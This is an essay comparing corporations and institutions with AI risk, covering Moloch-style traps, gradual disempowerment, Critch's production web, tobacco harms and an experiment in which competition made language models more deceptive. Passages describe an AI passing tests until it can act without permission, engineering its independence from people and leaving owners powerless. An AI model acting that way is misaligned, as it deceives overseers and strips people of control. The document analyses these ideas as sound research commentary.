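Suppose a project would take one person 100 days of thinking, and 20 of those days can't be divided among several people. A thousand people would need just over 20 days, and hiring more can't bring it below 20. A single mind that thinks a hundred times faster would finish in one day. If the project also includes 30 days of waiting for a laboratory culture to grow, the fast mind needs 31 days and the thousand people need about 50, so its advantage is much smaller. Grace expects the same pattern in research generally, with very rapid progress where thinking was the main obstacle and much less in fields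 such as medicine.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, reports his figures for hardware speed. Electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons and can signal to each other about two million times faster. But a machine may need many more steps than a brain does for the same thought, so component speeds alone do not determine how fast a superintelligence would think.

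The same notes describe how slowly a large organisation thinks. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react as fast as any other person, but the company's own contribution came months or years earlier, when it wrote the procedures and hired the guard. Governments are also slow, but they can regulate companies partly because companies are slow too. Stross complained that rules about software already arrive too late.

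### Copies and self-improvement

A firm that wants another engineer as good as its best one has to find her, persuade her to move and wait while she learns the job, whereas it can already run the same software on more computers. Arbital also claims that copies of a superintelligence would cooperate perfectly, which is much less certain.

Commenters on a LessWrong post about organisations disagreed about how well copies of one mind would cooperate. One imagined uploading his mind to thousands of computers and taking over the world with the copies, since they would all share his goals. Another replied that the copies would soon become different people as each did its own work, and might find it only slightly easier to work together than thousands of strangers would. He noted that people already have trouble cooperating with their own future selves, such as when they procrastinate. A software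 designer may be able to avoid some of these problems, but we can't assume so.

They were discussing Sebastian Benthall's post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*. Benthall accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to make itself more intelligent, and argues that organisations already do. An organisation, which he takes to include its computers, can raise money, buy more computing power, hire analysts and pay for AI research. If a self-improving system with motives unlike human ones is alarming, he argues, people should be concerned about organisations with such motives.

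Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Benthall that organisations don't count as superintelligent because they can't match people at everything people do. He added that human brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall answers that an oil company doesn't need to match people at tasks like composing music, and that many organisations already own computer systems that large.

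The second answer is a good one. AlphaGo ran on a company's warehouse of computers and played Go better than any of the company's staff could. But if an organisation becomes much smarter because it owns better AI, the improvement comes from the AI, which supports the rationalist view that machines deserve the most attention.

The people in a company are much harder to upgrade than a computer program. Arbital gives the example of a possible improvement, the internal prediction market, in which employees bet on matters such as whether a product will ship on time. Very few companies have tried one, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Attempts to reorganise tend to produce more rules and paperwork. A company can train its staff but cannot rewrite how they think, while programmers can change any line of a program. Present language models are harder to edit in this way,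 because nobody can tell which of a model's parameters to change to make it wiser.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate on the subject in 2008, when Hanson, an economist, asked whether investors should fund "UberTool", an imaginary firm that would use its tools to make better tools until it took over much of the economy. He compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and hoped that his group's tools would help it build still better ones. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, but his group did not take over any part of the economy.

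A system that improves itself can do so quickly or slowly. Suppose each round of improvement makes it 10% better. If a round takes a week, the system will be about 140 times better after a year. If a round takes a year, it will be only 10% better. If each yearly round also gives half the gain of the one before, the system will never become much more than 20% better than it was at the start. Only the first of these systems would overwhelm everyone else.

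Some evidence suggests that scientific research yields diminishing returns. A commenter on the notes to Bostrom's chapter counted major advances using four published lists, and found that the number per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot read or even notice most of each other's work. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. He had done a simple experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and each one after that was much harder. If the physicist is right, a superintelligence will face harder problems too, but if the cause is poor organisation, a machine that could read everything might avoid it.

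Under Benthall's post, a commenter objected that organisations suffer badly from diminishing returns as they grow. Someone replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Diminishing returns have not stopped organisations from becoming very powerful, and they would not necessarily stop an AI.

### Staff who refuse and rivals who push back

Most companies depend on people to carry out their decisions. Arbital accepts that some, such as tobacco companies, have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, but points out that even their employees would object to dying for the firm. It allows that a board of directors could just conceivably manoeuvre itself into pressing a button that killed everyone, including the directors. Few companies come close to this, because the people inside them have families, consciences and a fear of prison.

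Employees' ability to refuse harmful work protects some people better than others. DuPont's staff kept using PFOA, perhaps because most of the harm fell on people outside the company. Employees are most likely to refuse when they would be harmed themselves or can clearly see who would be. Their ability to refuse is therefore a much stronger reason to expect that a company won't cause human extinction than that it won't poison a town.

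An AI with no human staff would not face such refusals, but today's AI systems still depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would try to end this dependence. It might hire people for small tasks, none of which would look suspicious on its own, until it controlled its own factories and supplies. Nobody has shown that this would work. Their argument depends most on this step, because a machine that still needed people would have a reason to keep them alive.

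Companies also have rivals as clever as they are. A firm that wants to break the rules has to consider how other firms, governments, customers and the press would respond. Its executives may also face punishment personally. Arbital notes that if a firm had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders would share the profit, while the people who arranged the murder would risk prison.

A superintelligence might quickly outpace its rivals. Suppose the leading AI project is two months ahead of the next one. That is a small lead for a human team. But if the leader's system starts to think a hundred times faster than people, it could do almost seventeen years of human thinking in those two months. It could use that time to improve itself again before the second project caught up. This scenario depends on how fast AI improves and how much of the work consists of thinking.

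Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep each other in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such AIs could agree to divide the available resources among themselves, and would then have a reason to exclude everyone else. On this view, a balance of power protects only those who have some power. For example, every army in nineteenth-century Europe depended on horses, but horses had no part in the balance of power between states.

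Grace thinks intelligence may matter less than this. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. She also cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. An AI might lack money, allies and other people's trust, which have often mattered more than intelligence. Both comparisons are suggestive, but the people in the second belong to one species and live under the same laws, and neither comparison shows what would happen with a much bigger gap in intelligence.

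One item on Arbital's list says that a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, is motivated to kill all opposition. This is true by definition, since somebody invented it to have that motive, so it doesn't help predict the motives of a real AI. The whole comparison has a mild version of this problem, because Arbital compares real companies, with their laziness and office politics, to a machine that does not yet exist.

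### Moloch and the trap on the lake

Rationalists have also criticised institutions at length. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", compares corporate values with human ones. Its author writes that companies rarely get bored and that he had never seen one give money to another without expecting something in return. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander agreed with Chiang that capitalism resembles a runaway AI. He had published a much longer attack on such systems four years earlier.

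That essay, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), takes its name from a god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* who devours people's lives. Alexander uses Moloch as a name for the kind of competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they care about. In one of his examples a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, unless the farm runs a filter, which costs its owner $300 a month. If k farms have no filter, a farm earns

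$1,000 − k dollars without a filter
$700 − k dollars with one

| Farms without a filter | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 500 | $200 | $500 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer makes $299 more by switching off his own filter, whatever the others do. If all thousand farmers do this, they end up with nothing, although each could have had $700. The factories that dumped waste in the river passed the damage on to people downstream, but the farmers switch off their filters even though they bear the damage themselves.

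The farmers need someone who can punish whoever switches off a filter. Alexander sees the same pattern in arms races, in countries that cut taxes to attract business and in other situations that have little to do with capitalism. Chiang blames managers who stop using their judgement, but the farmers may judge their situation perfectly and still be unable to escape it.

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) describes traps that last even though nobody gains by cheating. Scientists want to publish in the famous journals because universities look there when they hire, and universities look there because the best scientists publish there. A new journal with better rules will have trouble attracting anyone, since the first scientist to move would damage her career. If everybody moved at once, they might all be happy to stay. In Yudkowsky's harshest example, he believed that American hospitals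 were killing some infants who needed intravenous feeding by giving them a formula when doctors already knew of a better one.

These works suggest that rationalists fear machines even though they see what is wrong with institutions. Alexander's view of institutions is, if anything, bleaker than Chiang's, but he draws the opposite conclusion about AI. He argues that people have survived races to the bottom partly because competitors need healthy workers and willing customers, and that technology may remove this need. In his view, only a superintelligence with human values could stop these races for good, and one without those values would be the worst outcome.

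A critic could accept everything he says about the traps and still reject this remedy. If people cannot agree to keep a lake clean, they may not manage to build a superintelligence that serves everyone. People could also start with courts and regulators, which have freed them from many smaller traps.

### Powerful companies have not ended the world

Grace tests the usual argument for AI risk by replacing AI with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that are not quite those of humanity, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals people would want. They can do far more than any individual, and they gather money and influence. The argument therefore implies that they will take control of the future and ruin it. But hardly anyone believes that corporations will wipe out humanity, so the argument must be missing something.

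Grace suggests that companies might not have done worse because they are made up of people, who can hold them back, or because they may not be smart enough or single-minded enough. If one of these is the reason, anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous has to show that it does not also apply to AI. Arbital's points about speed, copying and staff are meant to show this. Grace's objection therefore defeats the short version of the argument, which relies only on powerful systems having the wrong goals, but not the longer version, which depends on several predictions coming true.

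The record of companies gives some reason for confidence. Their goals have been roughly acceptable, and laws and competitors have kept them in bounds well enough for humanity to survive. Humanity may also survive AI systems if they are roughly acceptable and fairly limited. Grace imagines AIs that try to increase Amazon's market share within the law. People buy a huge amount and sometimes wonder whether it is too much, but the AIs never have a reason to kill them.

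This objection is awkward for critics who say that markets and corporations already rule people. Grace describes the problems companies cause as ones that people and their organisations can more or less keep under control. A critic who agrees has good reason to fear AI less, but also has a weaker case against corporations. A critic who thinks people have already lost control can't cite companies as proof that indifferent systems are manageable. Critics can still say that companies do terrible damage short of extinction, which is compatible with everything Grace writes.

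### An AI as obedient as the Federal Reserve

In a 2025 discussion on a rationalist forum, a commenter asked readers to imagine an AI that took over the work of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and was just as easy to control. Congress asks the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and it broadly does so within the law. It sometimes makes mistakes, but none on the scale of destroying the sun. The commenter thought that if an AI with that much power behaved as well, people would call the alignment problem solved.

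This is a useful standard, because critics often compare institutions with what people would ideally want. The Federal Reserve fails by that measure, since its decisions can put people who had no say in them out of work. It looks well controlled compared with an AI that had the same power and no regard for the law. But the comparison assumes that a powerful AI would behave badly, which is the point in dispute. The commenter also picked one of the better-behaved institutions, and few people would consider an AI a success if it were only as well aligned as DuPont was in 1984.

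The commenter allowed that institutions might be harder to control than AI in other ways. They consist partly of human brains, which researchers cannot inspect directly. Nobody can copy the Federal Reserve and test it in a simulated financial crisis. Engineers can run an AI through the same crisis thousands of times before giving it any power, and retrain it if they dislike the result. This would make the AI much easier to control than a central bank, provided it behaved in a real crisis as it had in the tests. But a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe would have a reason to pass every test until it could act without human permission.

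## The view that institutions and AI are one problem

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state if enough AI systems took over the work that people now do. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or an AI that plots against anyone, even if each AI did what its owner asked.

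On this view, people don't have to choose between worrying about institutions and worrying about AI, because AI would do its damage through institutions. Kulveit and colleagues call today's economies and governments "fairly aligned", meaning that these broadly give people what they want, although they have also produced genocide and human trafficking. They therefore disagree with the critics who say institutions already override people, but they worry that this alignment depends on something AI could remove.

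### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions need them. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and customers have wages to spend, even if none of them cares about the others. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century.

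States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that wants willing soldiers has a reason to give them rights. Even a dictator needs police who will turn up and obey. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less, and political scientists have found that these governments also tend to listen to their citizens less.

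Culture has depended on people to spread it, so a harmful ideology can spread but tends to die out if it ruins the communities that believe in it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken this limit. They see an early sign in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, those conversations entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now reproduce the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little harm so far, but it spreads partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

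Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to add up. If AI can do both, an employer can choose between a person and software, and has to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules only for the person. Young people also have less reason to spend ten years learning a job that may disappear, and the resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to automate it.

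Managers who insist on human oversight could fall behind, like the factories that treated their waste while their rivals dumped it. Government offices may face similar pressure. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once software can allocate resources in seconds, human deliberation looks inefficient, and institutions will sensibly cut it.

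### If labour's share fell from 60% to 10%

A made-up country has a million workers and a small number of owners. Its national income is $100 billion, of which $60 billion goes to wages, so the average worker earns $60,000. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. Then AI takes over most of the work. National income stays the same, but wages fall to $10 billion.

The last two columns of the table show two ways to help the workers. In one, they own half of the country's capital. In the other, the government raises the tax on profits to about 62%, keeps as much for public services as it had at the start, and pays the rest to the workers.

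| | Labour gets 60% | Labour gets 10% | 10%, workers own half the capital | 10%, with a 62% profit tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income after tax | $42bn | $7bn | $45bn | $42bn |
| Owners' income after tax | $34bn | $76.5bn | $38bn | $34bn |
| Tax revenue | $24bn | $16.5bn | $16.5bn | $59bn |
| Part of tax revenue that comes from wages | 75% | 18% | 18% | 5% |

Without help, the workers have a sixth of their old spending money. A firm that used to sell them furniture will do better selling yachts to the owners or cooling equipment to data centres. The government loses almost a third of its revenue, and most of the rest comes from taxes on profits, so it will respond more to companies threatening to leave the country than to threats from workers.

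The workers' bargaining power also falls. If wages roughly measure what workers contribute, a month-long general strike costs the country about $5 billion before the change and $0.8 billion after it. Wages are a crude measure, because a few hundred power grid repairers could still bring everything to a halt if nothing could replace them.

Shared ownership and the higher tax both restore the workers' spending money, so a fall in labour's share doesn't by itself make anyone poor. But neither makes a strike more effective. With the tax, five of every six dollars the workers spend come from the government, which now hardly needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that this kind of redistribution shifts the burden, because people solve their economic problem by relying more on the state just as the state relies less on them. Owners of capital are in a stronger position because dividends don't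 depend on a yearly budget, but they still need courts that will enforce their claims.

Economic growth would help as well. If AI made the country six times richer, a 10% share would bring the average wage back to $60,000. But the owners would receive $540 billion against the workers' $60 billion, and the supply of land would be unchanged. Workers who bid against the owners for houses could lose out even if clothes and films became very cheap. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay comfortable but lose their say, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to afford food, land or energy. In their simple illustrative model, wages rise for a while before collapsing, so good wages in the early years of automation would not show that the danger had passed.

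### How trouble in one institution reaches the others

Governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and public opinion restrains both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks may not contain the damage, because companies can also influence governments and public opinion. Tobacco firms, for example, spent their profits on influencing both politicians and public attitudes to smoking.

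In the made-up country, the owners could spend some of their extra $42 billion on lobbying against the higher profit tax. Parliament might respond by limiting political messages written by AI, but then officials would decide what citizens may hear, just when they need those citizens less. Fixing one part of the system can weaken another part, though it doesn't have to. The paper explains how one failure could cause another and gives historical examples, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

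*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, connects this process to individual users. It holds that a person may have good reasons to defer to an AI's advice, but that deference becomes harmful if the advice distorts her view of the facts or replaces her own values. Teams of people and AI could then produce work that reflects values the people don't hold, and still outcompete people who work without AI because the teams are more efficient.

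### Critch's production web

Four years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, software that helps managers run their firms works so well that firms without it fall behind, and soon it runs most firms. Automated mining, building and manufacturing companies begin to trade mainly with each other, and can eventually operate without anyone outside their network. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. By the time people realise the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, it is too late to stop them.

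Critch then retells the story with the details changed. In one version AI replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks and regulators resist more, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. Every version ends the same way because the cause is competition to produce more, regardless of which person or machine takes each step.

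He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and someone who stops to look in a shop window soon catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that the structure of a market explains such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. He would ask whether the market has monopolies or unions, and whether companies have captured its regulators.

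The farm owners on Alexander's polluted lake face the same difficulty, since a new owner with better morals would have the same reasons to switch off the filter. Critch, like Chiang, therefore doubts that building one well-behaved AI would be enough. But Critch chose how his stories end, so the three versions illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it.

### Kasirzadeh's two kinds of catastrophe

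In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) connects the two worries through a different distinction, between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk, the kind people usually fear, involves one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, each survivable, until society is so fragile that an ordinary shock makes it collapse permanently.

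Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made people distrust all news, and governments watch everyone. Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official announcements won't cooperate with the rescue effort. Countries that might once have helped each other start fighting.

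Systems are much more likely to fail together when one failure can cause another. Suppose a society relies on five systems, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If instead the first has a 10% chance of failing and each failure gives the next system a 50% chance of failing too, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 160. Nobody knows the real figures, and Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to build and test models of how such failures interact.

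If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms that Gebru and her colleagues wanted people to attend to are also early stages of an existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake. Her argument does not make every harm from AI existential, though. A wrongful arrest in Detroit is a grave injustice, but showing that many such arrests make a whole society easier to topple would take a further argument.

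Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a crash that people would notice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline during which basic services may continue and the economy may grow every year. People might not notice this decline, or might not agree that it was a catastrophe.

### The socialist version

The journalist Garrison Lovely blames capitalism more directly. His Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) opens with Google co-founder Larry Page, who has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". Kulveit and colleagues write about a loss of control that no one has to intend, and Lovely adds that some powerful people would not mind it.

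He argues that an obedient AI as capable as a person would be an ideal employee for a capitalist, since it would need no wages and could not join a union. Companies therefore race to build it, and if it endangers everyone, most of the harm falls on other people. He also doubts that anyone could unplug such an AI, because by then it would be so valuable that shutting down the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. When friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, he takes this as a reason to expect companies to build superintelligent AI badly, rather than as reassurance.

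A reader objected that the Soviet Union, which had no capitalists, developed nuclear and biological weapons and was no more careful with them than capitalist countries were. The Chinese government also pushes hard for AI. Lovely agreed that socialist countries would feel strong pressure to build it too. But he thought companies had more to gain, because they save on wages and pass the risk on to others, while a government also has to consider stability and popular support. This leaves him with a weaker claim than "capitalism versus humanity", which is that competition for profit worsens a danger that competition between states could produce on its own.

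Lovely has since written a book, *Obsolete*. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he treats the replacement of workers as a political problem and notes that the AI companies have been remarkably open about wanting it. The reviewer describes a friend, a software engineer, whose colleagues now respond to every hard problem by asking why he doesn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI. Although he doesn't mind getting the answer, it bothers him that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority. He still has his job and salary, so this loss of authority is a small case of relative disempowerment.

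Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* starts from a concern about democracy and reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that AI can corrode liberal democracy just by strengthening capital's existing tendency to concentrate, without malfunctioning or falling into the wrong hands. He expects this even if AI makes most people better off in the near term.

### What competition does to language models

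Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. El and Zou (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two fairly small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by an OpenAI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each writing model on its winning versions. The made-up lender did much the same thing by keeping whichever letters brought in the most money.

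They tried a second method, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about each text. The table shows that method's results on texts about products, candidates and events that the models had not seen in training. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no gain. Another OpenAI model judged which texts were deceptive.

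| Task and model | Win rate after training | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where audiences liked the posts much more and false posts almost tripled. One of its posts said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. In a sales pitch, a trained model praised a watch case for its soft silicone, which the product description did not mention.

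Some of the headline figures are less impressive than they sound. El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The sales figure is a gain of 6.3 percentage points in win rate, not an increase in goods sold. The 14% comes from the first row of their table and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The judge scored the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the trained and untrained models had the same rate of misleading pitches.

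El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience they described only by age, income and similar facts. On average, misleading pitches increased again, but false claims in election texts did not. The most consistent result was an increase in populist rhetoric, which occurred for both models, with both training methods and both audiences. El and Zou count populism as misaligned because it stirs up division, though a populist statement can be true.

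The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But they couldn't buy the watch case, find that it wasn't silicone and return it. El and Zou accept that real users may know enough to punish false claims, which could reduce the deception. OpenAI refused to let them train one of its models on election material, which shows that a company can limit this kind of training when it decides to, though it had no comparable block for sales or social media.

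### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition may also lead AI companies to change their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

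The condition reflects the company's reasoning that if a firm level with its rivals stops, they will overtake it and AI will arrive almost as soon as it would have. A firm that considers itself more careful than its rivals can also argue that pausing would leave the most powerful systems to less careful developers.

That argument may be sound for each company and still leave the public with no company committed to stopping. Critch describes this pattern, and Anthropic is a striking example because it presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. The change is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it concerns what the company promises in advance, and Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it chooses. Outsiders also can't tell how far competition forced the decision and how far it gave the company a respectable reason to do what it wanted.

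### An AI that looks after its owner

Soon after Critch published his story, critics objected that it was hard to see why people would lose everything if AI systems faithfully served their owners. They argued that a loyal AI running a company would surely tell the board that the whole industry was heading for disaster. If oxygen were running out, the AI would work as hard to secure it for shareholders as it did to secure electricity for factories. These critics suspected that the AIs in the story were misaligned in the ordinary way, and that Critch had only obscured this by including so many companies.

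Critch replied that the boards themselves would give up control. At first the AI would check its decisions with the board. But meetings take time, so the directors would tell it to consult them less, and it would obey, perhaps after warning them. Every board would prefer all the boards to slow down, but each would find it too risky to slow down alone.

His critics also argued that it costs very little to look after people. Suppose one automated company grows by 10% a year, while another pays 0.1% of its assets to its human owners each year and so grows by 9.9%. After fifty years the first is less than 5% larger. Critch accepted that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values early in the race would bring a much bigger advantage. If not waiting for human decisions let a company grow by 15% a year instead of 10%, it would be 2.4 times as large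 as its rival after twenty years. The two sides therefore disagree about how much growth a company would lose by consulting people, rather than by supporting them.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with no competitors could cause the same loss of control. Even if its goal were to protect human welfare, each human override might set that goal back, so it could do best by leaving people with formal authority that they had no power to use. A city's AI, for example, might keep residents healthy and rich while making sure their votes never changed its plans. If this is right, the problem is not specific to markets, and reducing competition would not be enough to solve it. It would also mean that an AI could count as loyal when judged by its owner's welfare but not when judged by its owner's control.

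### Votes and property

People would keep their legal rights after they lost their jobs. Shareholders could tell companies what to do, and voters could elect a government that taxed the companies. Retired people already live without selling their labour, and politicians court them because they vote. In the made-up country, the million workers would easily outvote the owners.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that rights depend on people to enforce them. Soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with obedient machines would not face. Officials might also use AI to predict and prevent protests. Elections could continue while voters had less and less influence, because ministers relied on AI to draft, carry out and interpret laws.

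Retired people are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day and whom the state needs. Countries with oil are a closer comparison, and their experience is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests a state may keep serving people it no longer needs if its institutions are already strong. But Norway still depends on Norwegian police, judges and civil servants, whom AI might also replace.

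The workers in the made-up country have the most power while labour still gets 60% of national income, but that is also when they have the least reason to demand a share of the capital. By the time they obviously need one, a strike may do the country very little harm.

### Whether the outcome would be existential

Kulveit and colleagues claim that gradual disempowerment could be existential in either of Bostrom's senses, through extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who can no longer influence what happens to land, energy and food may lose the means to survive. Kulveit and colleagues also count it as an enormous loss of potential if people live comfortably but can never again decide what the economy is for.

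A falling labour share is not enough to get from the first stage to extinction, because the owners in the made-up country are people who would still want food and air. Extinction would also require control to pass from them to the machines, or competition so intense that even the owners couldn't protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues consider both possible, but they support this part of the argument much less fully than their claim that ordinary people would lose bargaining power.

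Permanence is also hard to establish. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That connection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to last. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer, because in their account the people who would have to organise a recovery no longer have any leverage.

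*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both papers, points out that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled while people were still doing a third of the work, companies and governments would continue to need them, and the decline might stop there.

The result could be bad even without extinction. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Indigenous artists produce remarkable work with modern tools and reach more people than ever, but their peoples live in states where others make most of the important decisions.

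## What the record of markets and bureaucracies shows

Kulveit and colleagues consider today's institutions fairly well aligned with people. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call markets and bureaucracies "regularly indifferent, and sometimes inimical" to individuals and groups. Both could be right, so testing the critics' premise requires looking at how much harm particular systems did and whether anyone managed to stop it.

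### Harm compared with what

Harm alone proves little about whether an institution is good or bad, since people die in good hospitals every day. Suppose a city's buses kill 10 people a year. Without buses, the passengers would drive, and 40 of them would die each year. With better brakes, which the city can easily afford, the buses would kill only 4. The buses save 30 lives a year compared with having no buses, but kill 6 more people than they would with better brakes. The same figures can support praise or condemnation, depending on which alternative the buses are compared with.

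Critics such as Chiang and Farrell do not want to abolish markets or bureaucracies, so the more relevant comparison is with the same institutions under better controls. A harm supports their case only if somebody could have avoided it with the knowledge and money available at the time.

Delay matters too, because 12 people die in the meantime if the city takes two years to fit the brakes, and 180 die if it takes thirty. So it helps to know when somebody in authority could have learned of a harm, and when the harm stopped or shrank.

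### Tobacco

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). UN News' *WHO hails Mauritius, Netherlands for tobacco control measures but global risks remain* gives an older WHO figure of 8.7 million, including 1.3 million from passive smoking. The total has fallen while the passive-smoking figure has risen, which suggests that much of the change comes from new estimates rather than from fewer deaths.

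Tobacco companies had good evidence of harm by 1950, when studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 American cigarette makers placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products did not injure health and promising to support research. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A 1969 document from the same company contains the line "Doubt is our product". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies still told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

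American cigarette packets carried a warning from 1966, and cigarette advertisements disappeared from radio and television in 1971. No federal agency had broad power over tobacco until 2009. WHO's member states adopted a tobacco treaty in 2003, 53 years after the cancer studies. The table shows how many countries now meet WHO's standard for the main measures.

| Measure | Countries that meet the standard | Share of world population |
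|---|---|---|
| Large picture warnings on packets | 110 | 62% |
| Comprehensive smoke-free laws | 79 | over a third |
| Complete ban on advertising | 68 | over a quarter |
| Tax of at least 75% of the price | 41 | 12% |

WHO considers tax the most cost-effective of these measures, yet it covers the fewest people.

In the countries that WHO surveyed, over 60% of smokers intended to quit, and the non-smokers killed by second-hand smoke never chose to smoke. Both facts weaken the defence that smoking is the smoker's choice. Better policies were also feasible. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in the early 2020s, without a ban on cigarettes. PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025) notes that the number of tobacco users worldwide fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, although the population grew by about 2 billion. People have partly corrected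 this harm, but over seventy years after the first strong evidence of it, tobacco still kills millions.

Private profit is only part of the reason governments are slow to restrict smoking. China's state-owned tobacco company makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes, and a finance ministry that relies on that income has much the same reason as a shareholder to delay restrictions.

### Why estimates of deaths from dirty air differ so much

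Burning coal, oil and gas produces fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. McDuffie and colleagues (2021) estimated that ending the use of these fuels would have avoided about 1 million deaths in 2017. Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) estimated the toll at 5.1 million deaths a year, and Vohra and colleagues (2021) estimated it at 8.7 million for 2018.

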